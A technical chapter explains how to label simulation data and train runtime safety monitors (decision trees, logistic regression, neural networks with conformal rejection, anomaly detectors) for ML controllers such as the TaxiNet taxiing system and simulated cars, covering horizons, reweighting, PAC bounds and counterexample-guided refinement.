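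| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Skid marks | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Label, *H* = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Label, *H* = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Label, *H* = 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |

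The violation happens at step 8, so τ = 8. At step 5, the violation is 8 − 5 = 3 seconds away, so the label is 1 for horizons of three and five seconds and 0 for a horizon of two. All three rows use the same run, but the number of dangerous examples rises from two to five as the horizon lengthens.

The dashes mark steps that engineers should leave out. The formula would label them 0 because the first violation no longer lies ahead, so step 8 would count as a safe example even though the aircraft is outside the limit. Cluitmans had a related problem after labelling each window by whether the cars were colliding exactly one second later. In the simulator used for the thesis, colliding cars pass through each other, so some windows in which the cars already overlapped were labelled safe. Cluitmans fixed this by making the moving car stop on contact.

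Labels near the end of a run can also be wrong. If the simulator had stopped after step 6, the record would contain no violation and the formula would label all six steps 0. With a horizon of three seconds, the labels of steps 5 and 6 would be wrong. It is safer to discard the last *H* seconds of any run that ends without a violation, because those labels depend on what would have happened after the run stopped. For a 30-second run and a three-second horizon, this removes a tenth of the data.

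The horizon has to leave the safe controller enough time to act. Cheng and colleagues set it to three seconds because earlier studies had found preventive action effective between 0.5 and 3 seconds before impact. They chose the upper end to get early warnings, and they list this choice as a threat to validity.

With a short horizon, dangerous windows are much rarer than dangerous runs. In Cheng and colleagues' training data, 33.6% of the highway runs end in a crash, but only 4.1% of the frames are labelled 1. A crash can make at most 60 frames dangerous (three seconds at 20 frames a second), and an average run has about 400 frames. At the intersection, 77.4% of the runs end in a crash and 16.6% of the frames are labelled 1.

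The property used to label runs can also differ from the system's specification. Torfah and colleagues mention a limit on the number of deviations from the centreline over a period, and their TaxiNet labels ignored short violations.

### Identical windows with different labels

Suppose the monitor for the invented run receives windows of two steps. With a horizon of three seconds, the window "yes, yes" occurs at steps 5, 6 and 7 and always has the label 1, while all other windows have the label 0. A monitor could learn this labelling perfectly. With a horizon of five seconds, the window "no, no" has the label 0 at step 2 but the label 1 at step 3, because nothing the monitor observes at step 3 indicates the skid marks ahead. With a horizon of two seconds, "yes, yes" has the label 0 at step 5 and the label 1 afterwards. How often identical windows receive different labels therefore depends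 on the horizon, the window length and the observed variables.

Some learning methods behave unpredictably when identical windows have different labels, so Torfah and colleagues suggest resolving these contradictions before training. The cautious way is to label every copy of a window dangerous if any copy is. In the example with the five-second horizon, this labels every clean stretch of runway dangerous. Cluitmans notes a similar problem with the strict definition of an ODD, under which a situation is safe only if every possible continuation is. A monitor that follows this definition has to raise an alarm even if only 0.1% of the continuations end in a violation.

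Cautious labels also depend on how much the engineers simulate. If a situation leads to a violation one time in a thousand, 10 examples of it have about a 1% chance of including a violation, so the situation will almost certainly be labelled "safe". With 1,000 examples, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Adding data therefore mainly makes the monitor more likely to raise an alarm, rather than more accurate.

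The other method is to average the 0 and 1 labels over all copies of a window, which gives the share of copies that were followed by a violation. This share approaches the ideal monitor's output as the number of runs grows, provided the runs come from the right distribution.

Torfah and colleagues give the example of averaging robustness values instead, but this can mislead. Suppose nine runs stay 1 metre inside the limit and a tenth exceeds it by 3 metres. The average is (9 × 1 − 3) / 10 = +0.6, which looks safe. If nine runs stay 0.1 metres inside and the tenth exceeds the limit by 1.5 metres, the average is (9 × 0.1 − 1.5) / 10 = −0.06, which looks like a violation. The risk is 10% in both cases, so averaging pass/fail labels is better for a monitor meant to estimate risk.

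Exact copies are common only when the inputs have few possible values. If the windows contain finely measured speeds and angles, hardly any two match, so the table seems free of contradictions even though the uncertainty remains. The learning algorithm has to deal with that uncertainty by grouping similar windows.

### Choosing the specification when rules conflict

Unlike TaxiNet, which has one rule, a car has many and sometimes can't obey them all. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road in front of it. If "stay in your lane" and "do not hit anyone" count equally, swerving and hitting the rider both get the label 1. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to raise alarms before successful evasive manoeuvres, and might take control away from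 the system in the middle of one.

*ScenicRules* is a benchmark that tests driving systems against 19 rules, which range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to passenger comfort. Chang and colleagues sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. If *m* rules have lower priority than a given rule, breaking that rule adds 2^*m* to the error value of the run. For example, if the rules are no collision, correct side of the road and lane keeping, in that order, their weights are 4, 2 and 1. A swerve that breaks both lower rules scores 3, less than the 4 for a collision. This holds for any number of rules, because the weights of all lower rules always add up to less than the weight of the rule above them.

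Chang and colleagues use these values to evaluate driving systems, not to train monitors, but a threshold can turn each value into a label. In the three-rule case, a threshold of 4 gives the label 1 to collisions only. Without a threshold, almost every run could count as a violation. In tests of two fairly simple driving agents, 77% to 99% of simulated runs broke at least one rule, partly because the sampler was searching for failures. A monitor trained on such labels would learn little except to raise an alarm constantly.

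The ranking also depends on the situation. By default, Chang and colleagues put safety-critical rules first, followed by compliance with the road layout. They suggest that progress may rank above road layout for an ambulance on duty, and that keeping distance should get more weight for a car with weak brakes. The default ranking agreed with human judgments of pairs of driving paths in 80.9% of cases. This is close to the most one could expect, since a typical annotator agreed with the group only about 84% of the time.

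Small changes in a rule's wording also matter. One version of the rule about the correct side of the road requires the whole car to be on that side, while another requires only its centre to be. Switching from the first version to the second changed the preferred path in 69 comparisons and lowered agreement with people by two percentage points.

Some of the rules don't suit short horizons. The progress rule, for example, requires the car to reach its destination eventually, and hardly any car does so within a given three seconds. Chang and colleagues also found that people blamed the car less when pedestrians had walked up to it, and they suggest separating violations by who caused them. That separation makes sense for grading a driving system, but it matters less for a monitor, because passengers need the warning whoever is at fault.

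### Correcting risk estimates for extra failures

Violations are often so rare that a monitor has few to learn from. Torfah and colleagues mention that engineers can add failures to the training set. This helps the monitor recognise danger, but it changes what its output means.

Suppose half of the training windows are dangerous, meaning that they precede a violation, but only 1% of windows in operation are. The monitor gives a window a score of 0.9. This score is correct on the training data, where nine out of ten windows with that score are dangerous. Because the training set contains equal numbers of dangerous and safe windows, the score must be nine times as common among the dangerous ones. Suppose 9% of dangerous windows and 1% of safe windows get this score. Out of 10,000 windows in operation, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe, so the score appears on 9 dangerous windows and 99 safe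 ones. The actual risk for a window with this score is therefore 9 / 108, or about 8%.

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

true odds = odds from the score × (odds in operation / odds in training)

Here the odds are 9 × (1/99) / 1 = 1/11, which is again a risk of 1/12, or about 8%. The risk would reach 50% only at a score of 0.99.

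The correction doesn't change how the scores rank windows by risk. Engineers need it when they treat the score as a probability, but not when they set the alarm threshold by counting false alarms in realistic runs, where false alarms are hard to avoid because violations are rare. The correction has to use the share of dangerous windows, not of dangerous runs. In Cheng and colleagues' highway data, these shares differ by a factor of eight.

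The calculation assumes that dangerous windows in training look like dangerous windows in operation, and likewise for safe ones. This is true if engineers simply repeat randomly chosen failures from ordinary runs. It isn't true if an active sampler has found the failures, because they then come mostly from a few conditions. In that case, each run needs its own weight. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in the original program and *q*(*x*) its probability under the sampler, the weight is

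*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

A scenario that the sampler drew five times too often gets a weight of 1/5, and every window from that run inherits the weight. For continuous features, *p* and *q* are probability densities. The cross-entropy search on TaxiNet, which ended up concentrating on the runway intersection, shows what such weights look like. For the starting position alone, they are:

| Start of run (metres down the runway) | Share in program | Share after search | Weight |
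|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| 1,200–1,400 | 10% | 16% | 0.63 |
| 1,400–1,600 | 10% | 79% | 0.13 |
| Everywhere else | 70% | about 1% | about 70 |

Out of 1,000 runs from the search distribution, about ten would start in the last row, and each would count as much as 550 runs at the intersection. The weights are correct on average, but one unusual run among those ten could change the risk estimate for most of the runway. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 20, so the 1,000 weighted runs estimate an overall average about as precisely as 20 ordinary runs would.

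Engineers can prevent this by drawing half of the runs from the original program. The combined distribution is then at least half of *p* everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2. Runs from the original program are also necessary if the sampler never visits part of the scenario space, because weights can't make up for missing runs. They are useful with Bayesian optimisation too, since it picks each point using earlier results and may not provide a *q*(*x*) to divide by.

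These weights also restore the original share of violations, so engineers shouldn't apply the odds correction on top of them. Engineers can also set *p* to a distribution other than the one in the program without running new simulations. For an airport where it rains a tenth of the time, rather than the third assumed in the TaxiNet program, rainy runs would get a weight of 0.1 / 0.333 = 0.3 and dry runs 0.9 / 0.667 = 1.35.

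## Fitting a monitor to the labelled data

Once the windows have labels and weights, a learning algorithm searches for a rule that gives a verdict on any window, including windows that never came up in simulation. Engineers must first choose the form of the rule, which can be an automaton, a decision tree, a formula with a few weights or a neural network. The choice affects how many runs they need and whether anyone can check the rule by reading it.

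### Why exact learning fits badly

A finite automaton is a classic form for a monitor. It has a fixed number of states, reads one input symbol at each time step, and looks up its next state in a table. For example, an automaton that raises an alarm after three consecutive steps on skid marks needs four states, for counts of zero, one, two and three. A step on clean runway returns the count to zero.

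Exact learning means finding the simplest automaton that gives the right verdict on every labelled trace. If the traces covered everything that could happen, the resulting monitor would be perfect. Torfah and colleagues see noise and the number of input symbols as obstacles to using exact learning on simulator data.

Many efficient exact algorithms require noise-free data, but simulators aren't fully deterministic, and rounding gives slightly different situations the same symbol. Suppose 990 of 1,000 aircraft leave the centreline after three steps on skid marks, and ten stay on it by luck. If the ten traces are identical to the others, no automaton can match all the labels. If they differ in some irrelevant detail, such as the hour the run started, the algorithm has to add states that make the monitor's output depend on that detail. Engineers can relabel contradictory windows as dangerous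 before training, but Torfah and colleagues expect this to produce very conservative monitors.

A symbol combines the values of all observed variables at one time step. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues consider a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 intervals for the initial position, and skid marks or none:

16 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 6,144 symbols

A high-quality monitor would need finer divisions and so even more symbols. The automaton's table has an entry for every pair of state and symbol, so even the four-state skid-mark counter has 24,576 entries. Only the skid marks change during a run, so each run covers one of the 3,072 combinations of the other variables, and 500 runs cover at most 500 of them. Standard algorithms for learning automata treat symbols as unrelated names, so they can't use the similarity between 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. to fill the gaps. Exact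 learning from a fixed data set with many symbols is also NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Torfah and colleagues recommend approximate learning, which accepts some wrong verdicts on the training data and tries to minimise the total penalty for them. Skurka and colleagues allow for uncertainty differently, by learning a Markov model, which describes how likely the system is to move from one state to another.

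### Decision trees and the cost of errors

A decision tree sorts windows by a series of tests, each of which usually compares one feature with a limit. Every path ends at a leaf, which contains the verdict. A single test such as "later than noon" covers six hours of the TaxiNet program, so the tree can also classify hours that have few runs.

To build a tree, standard algorithms try many possible tests and keep the one that best separates dangerous windows from safe ones. A common measure is the Gini impurity, the probability that two windows drawn at random from a group have different labels. If a share *p* of the group is dangerous, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is zero when all the labels agree. Here are 100 invented TaxiNet windows:

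| Conditions | Windows | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, clear | 20 | 0 |
| Morning, cloudy | 30 | 0 |
| Afternoon, clear | 20 | 14 |
| Afternoon, cloudy | 30 | 6 |

The impurity of the whole table is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Splitting the windows at noon gives a morning group with an impurity of 0 and an afternoon group with 0.48, an average of 0.24. Splitting them by cloud gives 0.46 for clear skies and 0.18 for cloudy ones, an average of 0.29 when weighted by group size. The algorithm therefore tests the time first, then splits the afternoon group by cloud, which produces one leaf with a risk of 70% and another with 20%.

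The verdict at each leaf depends on how bad a missed alarm is compared with a false one. If a missed alarm is *c* times as bad, an alarm at a leaf with risk *p* is worthwhile when *c* × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 / (*c* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 17% if a missed alarm is five times as bad.

| Cost of a missed alarm | Alarm in | False alarms | Missed alarms |
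|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | Clear afternoons | 6 | 6 |
| Five times a false alarm | All afternoons | 30 | 0 |

The second monitor misses six fewer alarms but raises 24 more false ones. Engineers can also weight the errors while the algorithm is choosing the tests, which may produce a different tree. In the TaxiNet experiment, Torfah and colleagues weighted the errors so that their monitors raised more false alarms but misclassified fewer of the situations in which the aircraft left the runway.

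### The TaxiNet monitors

For this experiment, Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations in X-Plane. They used the sixteen-line Scenic program and the specification that gives the aircraft ten seconds to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline.

They labelled each time step by skipping the next five steps, the prediction horizon, and checking the ten after that. The label was "safe" if the specification held in at least eight of those ten. For a window that ends at step 20, the label depends on steps 26 to 35, and three bad steps among them make the window dangerous. Steps 21 to 25 don't affect the label, so the horizon works as a minimum warning time. If the aircraft strays at step 22 and is back by step 26, the window counts as safe despite the violation. Ignoring those steps makes sense if the safe controller needs five steps to have any effect, but a monitor that agrees with every label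 can still miss short violations.

The researchers then used an algorithm for optimal decision trees, which searches for the best tree as a whole instead of fixing one test after another. Their first monitor received a single time step with only the static conditions, which were the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's initial configuration. The resulting tree raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather. It raised far fewer afternoon alarms under heavy cloud, when the aircraft casts no visible shadow. The algorithm thus identified the same weakness from labelled runs that people had earlier found by analysing failures, even though its input data had no column for the shadow.

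With this monitor switched on, the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet along it. A long stretch of black skid marks covers the white centreline there, and TaxiNet's estimates were wrong on images of that stretch. The first monitor couldn't have warned of this because its inputs stay the same throughout a run.

Torfah and colleagues therefore trained a second monitor, which also received information about skid marks and used windows of ten steps. After ten steps on skid marks, the monitor raised an alarm and switched to the mock human controller, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. Once the aircraft had left the marks, the monitor switched back to TaxiNet.

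As evidence, Torfah and colleagues present example runs with and without the monitors, in which the monitored aircraft stay closer to the centreline. They give no rates of false or missed alarms and don't say how many of the 500 simulations they kept for testing. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find real causes of failure, but not how reliable the finished monitor is. The second monitor also reacts only after ten steps on the marks, during which the aircraft is already relying on bad estimates.

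### How many runs a guarantee needs

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a theory of what a learning algorithm can guarantee from a limited number of examples. Engineers choose an acceptable error rate ε and failure probability δ. A PAC algorithm that receives enough independent examples from a fixed distribution will, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a monitor that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. The guarantee is only probable because the training examples might, by chance, be unrepresentative.

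The number of examples depends on how many different monitors the algorithm can choose from. Take decision trees with three levels of tests and 20 yes/no features. Such a tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests, each using one of 20 features, and 8 leaves with one of two verdicts. There are therefore at most

*N* = 20⁷ × 2⁸ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ trees.

First assume that one of these trees is perfect, and that the algorithm picks any tree that makes no mistakes on the training data. A bad tree, with a true error rate above ε, gets *m* independent examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than *e*^(−ε*m*). The probability that any bad tree gets through is at most *N* times that. To keep it below δ, the engineers need

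*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is (26.5 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 590 examples. The number is small for a choice among 330 billion trees because it grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Adding a fourth level of tests roughly doubles the number required.

Usually no tree is perfect, because identical windows can have different outcomes. The algorithm then picks the tree with the fewest training errors, and the engineers need to know that training errors are a fair guide to true ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the number of examples at which every tree's training error is within ε of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ:

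*m* ≥ ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

This gives 30.2 / 0.005, or about 6,040 examples. Even with that many, the chosen tree may be up to ten percentage points worse than the best one, because the training error may be five points too low for the chosen tree and five points too high for the best tree. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 151,000 examples.

These examples must be independent, but windows from the same run aren't. If each run contributes only one example, even the smaller figure exceeds the 500 simulations in the TaxiNet experiment. The bounds cover the worst case, so less data may be enough to learn a good monitor in practice, but without the theoretical guarantee.

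A monitor that meets a 5% error target can also be useless. In the highway data that Cheng and colleagues collected for their monitor, only 4.1% of frames are dangerous, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would have an error rate of 4.1% and meet the target while missing every dangerous frame. Engineers need separate limits for missed and false alarms, and they need enough independent examples of danger to check the limit on missed alarms.

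Torfah and colleagues describe a PAC monitor informally as one that will probably be correct on most traces observed at runtime. The theory supports this only if the runtime traces follow the same distribution as the simulated ones.

### Combining several trees

An ensemble combines several monitors to reduce the effect of individual mistakes. Torfah and another group of co-authors studied ensembles of decision trees in 2023. According to Cluitmans, they trained the trees on data from Scenic simulations and combined the trees' verdicts in one of two ways. The first was a majority vote. The second used multi-armed bandits, which are methods for choosing repeatedly between options of unknown quality, to select the action with the lowest risk.

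Suppose three monitors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five such monitors, the probability falls to 0.9%. The 2023 study gives a bound of this kind, in which the estimated risk of misclassification falls exponentially with the number of monitors and in proportion to the risk of each one. Ensembles also did better in its experiments on a driving system.

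An ensemble helps more when its members' errors are more independent. Combining trees trained on different random samples can cancel out their chance errors. But if none of the trees has skid marks among its inputs, they all tend to miss the same dangerous stretch of runway, and adding more trees doesn't help. In the TaxiNet experiment, adding a new observed variable solved the problem.

The voting rule also affects the balance between missed and false alarms. If any one of the three monitors can trigger the alarm, a dangerous window goes unnoticed only when all three miss it, so the miss rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. But the false alarm rate on safe windows rises from 10% to 27%.

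### Trees in three driving scenarios

Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis at Radboud University reports the alarm and crash rates that are missing from the TaxiNet account, although for a much simpler system. A car follows its lane using a simple algorithm without machine learning and must not hit a parked car. The monitor's input covers five time steps and consists of the distances from the car's front left and front right to the parked car, how fast each distance is changing, and the steering angle. The monitor has to predict a collision one second ahead, and the car brakes after an alarm.

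The first scenario is the proof of concept in which the same-lane column gives away the outcome. In the second, both cars start on the centreline of a randomly chosen lane, and this column is missing. In the third, the car has to pull out from a parking space behind the parked car, which involves much more steering. Cluitmans trained the tree in 50 rounds with 2,000 simulated runs each, and tested the final tree with these results:

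| Scenario | Crashes without monitor | Crashes with monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome fixed by lane | 27.40% | 0.00% | 27.40% |
| Driving along a road | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
| Pulling out | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

In the second and third scenarios, the share of runs with a late alarm equals the share with a crash. An alarm counts as late if the monitor had not given a warning by one second before the collision. Braking was therefore enough to prevent a crash whenever the alarm came in time, and the remaining crashes were due to the monitor.

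The table doesn't give the number of false alarms, because braking changes the rest of the run, but we can calculate a range from it. Without the monitor, 35.48% of the pulling-out runs would have crashed, and with it 5.40% still did. The monitor raised a necessary alarm in between 30.08% and 35.48% of the runs, depending on how many of the remaining crashes had a late alarm rather than none. The other alarms were unnecessary, and they occurred in between 39% and 44% of the runs. The same calculation for the second scenario gives only 2% to 4%.

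Cluitmans attributes the high alarm rate in the third scenario to overfitting, meaning the tree had adapted to accidental details of its training data. The tree grew from 213 to 415 nodes during training, and in some late rounds it raised an alarm in almost every run. The monitor was arguably better near the start, when both the crash rate and the alarm rate were relatively low. The final figures also come from the scenes that Cluitmans used to train the first monitor, so results on new scenes could be worse.

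The form of the tree may be part of the problem, since each test uses only one feature. A car 10 metres from an obstacle and closing at 5 metres per second has two seconds left. A car 4 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second has four. The test "distance below 5 metres" flags the second car and misses the first, which is in more danger. To approximate the boundary, the tree needs many separate tests of distance and speed, like steps approximating a slope, and each test leaves fewer examples for learning the next. If engineers add a column for distance divided by closing speed, a single test can represent the boundary. Cluitmans suggests random forests (ensembles of varied trees), neural networks, or tests that use several features at once, but warns that such tests can also overfit.

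### Logistic regression with little data

Logistic regression is even simpler than a tree. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

In an invented example, the constant is −3, rain adds 2, and an intersection adds 1.5. The risk is then 5% on a dry, straight road, 27% in rain, 18% at a dry intersection, and 62% at an intersection in rain.

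Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, compared such monitors with neural networks trained on the same amount of data. They tested lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA, first on its own and then in city traffic where the car also had to avoid collisions. The cars had 15 neural-network controllers, and the monitor chose the one with the lowest predicted risk in the current conditions, such as the weather and distance to other cars. If even that risk was too high, the monitor switched to a safe controller.

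In the test with controllers that each performed well in different conditions, the logistic monitors led to more safe runs than the neural ones. The same was true when the test included conditions for which none of the controllers had been trained. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suggest that the neural networks would need more data. They used 1,000 simulated runs for each monitor, an average of about 67 per controller, which is very little for a neural network.

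With a tolerance for false alarms of up to 30%, the share of safe runs rose to as much as 80% in the lane-keeping scenario and 70% in traffic. These monitors therefore make poor controllers safer, but even in the best cases 20% of lane-keeping runs and 30% of traffic runs were still unsafe.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also prove that their method approaches the best monitor of this form as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes that the true risk follows the logistic formula, which can be false. Dark clouds made TaxiNet perform worse at 8 a.m. and better at 2 p.m., but a logistic monitor with separate features for clouds and time gives clouds the same weight all day. Engineers would have to add a feature for the combination. A tree doesn't need one, because it can test for clouds separately in its morning and afternoon branches.

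### Monitors that reject uncertain predictions

Neural networks do much better when data are plentiful and the monitor knows the system's state exactly. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a given time. They used six mathematical models, including a cruise controller, an artificial pancreas and a helicopter with 29 state variables. They sampled 20,000 states for each model, or 100,000 for the helicopter, and labelled them using a simulator or a verification program.

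The networks had three hidden layers of ten neurons each and correctly classified 99.68% of test states on average. Simpler methods were often nearly as accurate. A support vector machine, which separates the two classes with the widest possible margin, was within two percentage points of the network on five of the six systems. On the sixth, a model of a nerve cell, its accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 99.8% for the network.

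To catch the remaining errors, the monitor can reject its own prediction as unreliable instead of outputting "safe" or "dangerous". Bortolussi and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a method that compares each new prediction with earlier ones whose correct answers are known. They keep 30% of the sampled states out of the network's training and give each a score, which is higher when the network assigned less probability to the correct answer.

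Suppose there are 1,000 such states, and the network gives a new state a 90% probability of being dangerous. If we define an answer's score as one minus its probability, "dangerous" scores 0.1 and "safe" scores 0.9. If only 20 of the 1,000 known states score above 0.1, the credibility of the prediction is 20 / 1,000, or 2%. The network was more certain of the correct answer in the other 98%. If three known states score above 0.9, the confidence in "dangerous" is 1 − 3 / 1,000, or 99.7%. "Safe" is therefore very unlikely, but the state is unusual for the network.

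The researchers then trained a second classifier on these pairs of numbers to recognise the pattern typical of wrong predictions. On average, it caught 99.5% of the network's errors and rejected about 5% of all predictions. Engineers can tune it to avoid missed alarms more strictly than false ones. The whole calculation took between 1.4 and 4 milliseconds, fast enough to run during operation.

The rejected states are also useful for further training. After one round of retraining on such states, the rejection rate fell from 3.5–6.8%, depending on the system, to 0.5–4.5%, and average accuracy rose to 99.82%. Retraining on the same number of randomly chosen states helped little. In the best case, the network made four errors on 10,000 test states, and the monitor rejected all four. But it also rejected 47 correct predictions, about twelve for every error.

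Bortolussi and colleagues also tried Bayesian neural networks, which estimate uncertainty by treating their weights as random quantities. These networks caught 86% or 95% of errors, depending on the training method, and needed much more careful tuning.

Engineers decide what happens after a rejection. If a rejection triggers the safe controller, rejecting a correct "safe" prediction has the same effect as a false alarm. A monitor that makes 20 predictions a second and rejects 5% of them will reject one a second on average, although the rejections would probably cluster in borderline situations.

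The method is harder to apply to a system like TaxiNet. Four of the six models are deterministic, so the state determines whether a violation will follow, and the network only has to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe states. By contrast, a TaxiNet monitor that observes the weather and the time but not the aircraft's position will receive some windows that lead to a violation in, say, 20% of cases. A yes/no prediction for such a window would be unreliable however certain the network was. The monitor would have to reject these windows every time or report the probability of a violation instead. Bortolussi and colleagues leave noise and incomplete observations to future work.

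### Detectors trained on normal runs

All of these monitors, and Cheng and colleagues' EvoEye, learn from labelled failures. Other detectors need only examples of normal operation and raise an alarm when something looks unusual. Dario and colleagues describe a similar range among monitors of the operational design domain. Some check high-level conditions such as the state of the vehicle or its environment, while others check whether inputs fit the range and distribution of the network's data.

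A well-known example is SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues presented in 2020 in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a camera image into a small set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. Because the autoencoder has trained only on normal driving, its reconstruction error is larger for unfamiliar scenes. SelfOracle tracks this error over a series of images and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

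Engineers can set the threshold without examples of failures by choosing what rate of false alarms to accept on normal images. This rate needs to be very low. If one normal image in 1,000 exceeds the threshold and the camera takes 20 images a second, a false alarm occurs every 50 seconds on average.

In a driving simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds in advance. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues reported 98%, up to three seconds in advance, for ThirdEye, which detects unusual patterns in attention maps. These maps show the parts of the image that most influence the driving network. In both studies, the researchers caused failures by adding conditions absent from the driving network's training data, such as bad weather. Unusual images therefore tended to coincide with danger, which made failures easier for this kind of detector to predict than failures in familiar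 conditions would be.

TaxiNet's afternoon failures show why the choice of normal data matters. If engineers trained a detector on images from a human pilot taxiing at all hours, it would treat the aircraft's shadow as normal and raise no alarm while TaxiNet veered off the line. If they used only images from runs in which TaxiNet met its specification, shadows would be much rarer in the training data and more likely to trigger an alarm. But selecting those runs requires labelling them, which the method was meant to avoid. Either detector may also raise alarms about harmless novelties, such as a new building beside the runway.

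Still, these detectors can train on recordings of real, uneventful operation, whereas a monitor that needs many failures depends on a simulator to produce them. The detectors can also react to something that no scenario program included. Engineers could use one alongside a monitor trained on failures, but if either can trigger the switch, the system gets the false alarms of both.

### Readability and accuracy

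Torfah and colleagues argue that a monitor has to be more trustworthy than the system it watches, and that people or verification tools should be able to inspect it. They expect that making a monitor easy to inspect will reduce its accuracy to some extent, since a monitor with many inputs is harder to understand. Simple monitors, such as small decision trees, may also fail to capture how a system becomes unsafe. Engineers can limit the depth of a tree or the size of a network during training, which also saves memory and computing time on the aircraft.

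The experiments suggest that whether readability conflicts with accuracy depends on the task and the amount of data. Logistic regression was both easier to read and more accurate than a neural network with 1,000 runs. With tens of thousands of exactly known states, the neural network was more accurate, by a wide margin on the nerve-cell model.

Using a tree does not guarantee that people can read the result. A tree with three levels of tests has at most eight leaves, and an engineer can check each one against what is known about the system. Cluitmans's final tree for the pulling-out scenario has 415 nodes, 208 of them leaves, and was too large to print legibly in the thesis. It had lost readability, the main advantage of a tree, and still raised unnecessary alarms in about two fifths of runs. When a tree gets this large, it makes sense to look for a better feature first and then to consider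 a neural network that can reject uncertain predictions.

Reading a small tree is most useful for finding out what the algorithm has learned. If the tree tests only whether two cars share a lane, engineers can see at once that one column gives away the label. If it raises alarms on clear afternoons, they can investigate what is different about those hours, which may help them repair the network itself. But a tree can't show a variable that was missing from its training data. The first TaxiNet monitor didn't reveal the skid marks, and Torfah and colleagues discovered them only when they reran the simulator with the monitor switched on.

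## Improving the monitor with targeted simulations

Engineers can make such reruns routine by testing the monitor on new simulations, collecting the counterexamples (runs in which it gives the wrong verdict), and retraining it with those runs included. Researchers call this counterexample-guided refinement. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) combines it with conformance testing, which uses newly sampled runs to check whether the monitor agrees closely enough with the system's behaviour. The paper applies the combination to a case from autonomous driving.

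### The refinement loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Sample runs from the scenario program, label them and train a first monitor.
2. Sample a batch of new runs and compare the monitor's verdicts with the correct labels.
3. If the monitor makes few enough errors, accept it and stop.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexamples to the training data, train a new monitor and return to step 2.

Engineers have to decide what "few enough" means, because even the ideal monitor is sometimes wrong. In the 2023 study of monitor ensembles, which appeared in the conference volume *Runtime Verification*, edited by Katsaros and Nenzi (2023), the researchers define the best monitor as the one that minimises

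share of false alarms + *w* × share of missed alarms

where *w* expresses how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one.

Cluitmans trained the decision trees for the simulated car with a variation of this loop. In the scenario where the car drives along a road, the crash rate suddenly fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds, while the alarm rate hardly changed. The tree had just grown by about 70 nodes, which probably explains the improvement. But the monitor for the pulling-out scenario became oversensitive in later rounds, so engineers should keep the monitor from every round rather than only the last one.

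Adding only the monitor's errors to the training data can also distort its estimate of risk. Suppose 1,000 training windows look identical to the monitor and 200 of them precede a violation. The risk is 20%, so if missed violations and false alarms are equally bad, the monitor is right not to raise an alarm. In the next 1,000 such windows, it misses about 200 violations. If the engineers add only these counterexamples, 400 of 1,200 training windows, or 33%, now precede a violation. After four rounds, the share is 1,000 of 1,800, or 56%, and the monitor starts raising alarms, 80% of which are false because the true risk is still 20%. The next round adds 800 false alarms as counterexamples, the share drops to 38%, and the monitor stops raising alarms. Adding all the new runs, including those on which the monitor was right, avoids this problem.

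Letting the monitor intervene during the test also makes false alarms hard to identify. Cluitmans's car braked after every alarm, so when no crash followed, the monitor had either prevented one or raised a false alarm. Repeating the run without the monitor doesn't show which, because the simulated driving uses random numbers and a stopped car uses fewer of them, which changes all the later scenes. A loop that detects missed alarms but not false ones will tend to make the monitor more and more sensitive. This, along with overfitting, may have contributed to the high alarm rate in the pulling-out scenario.

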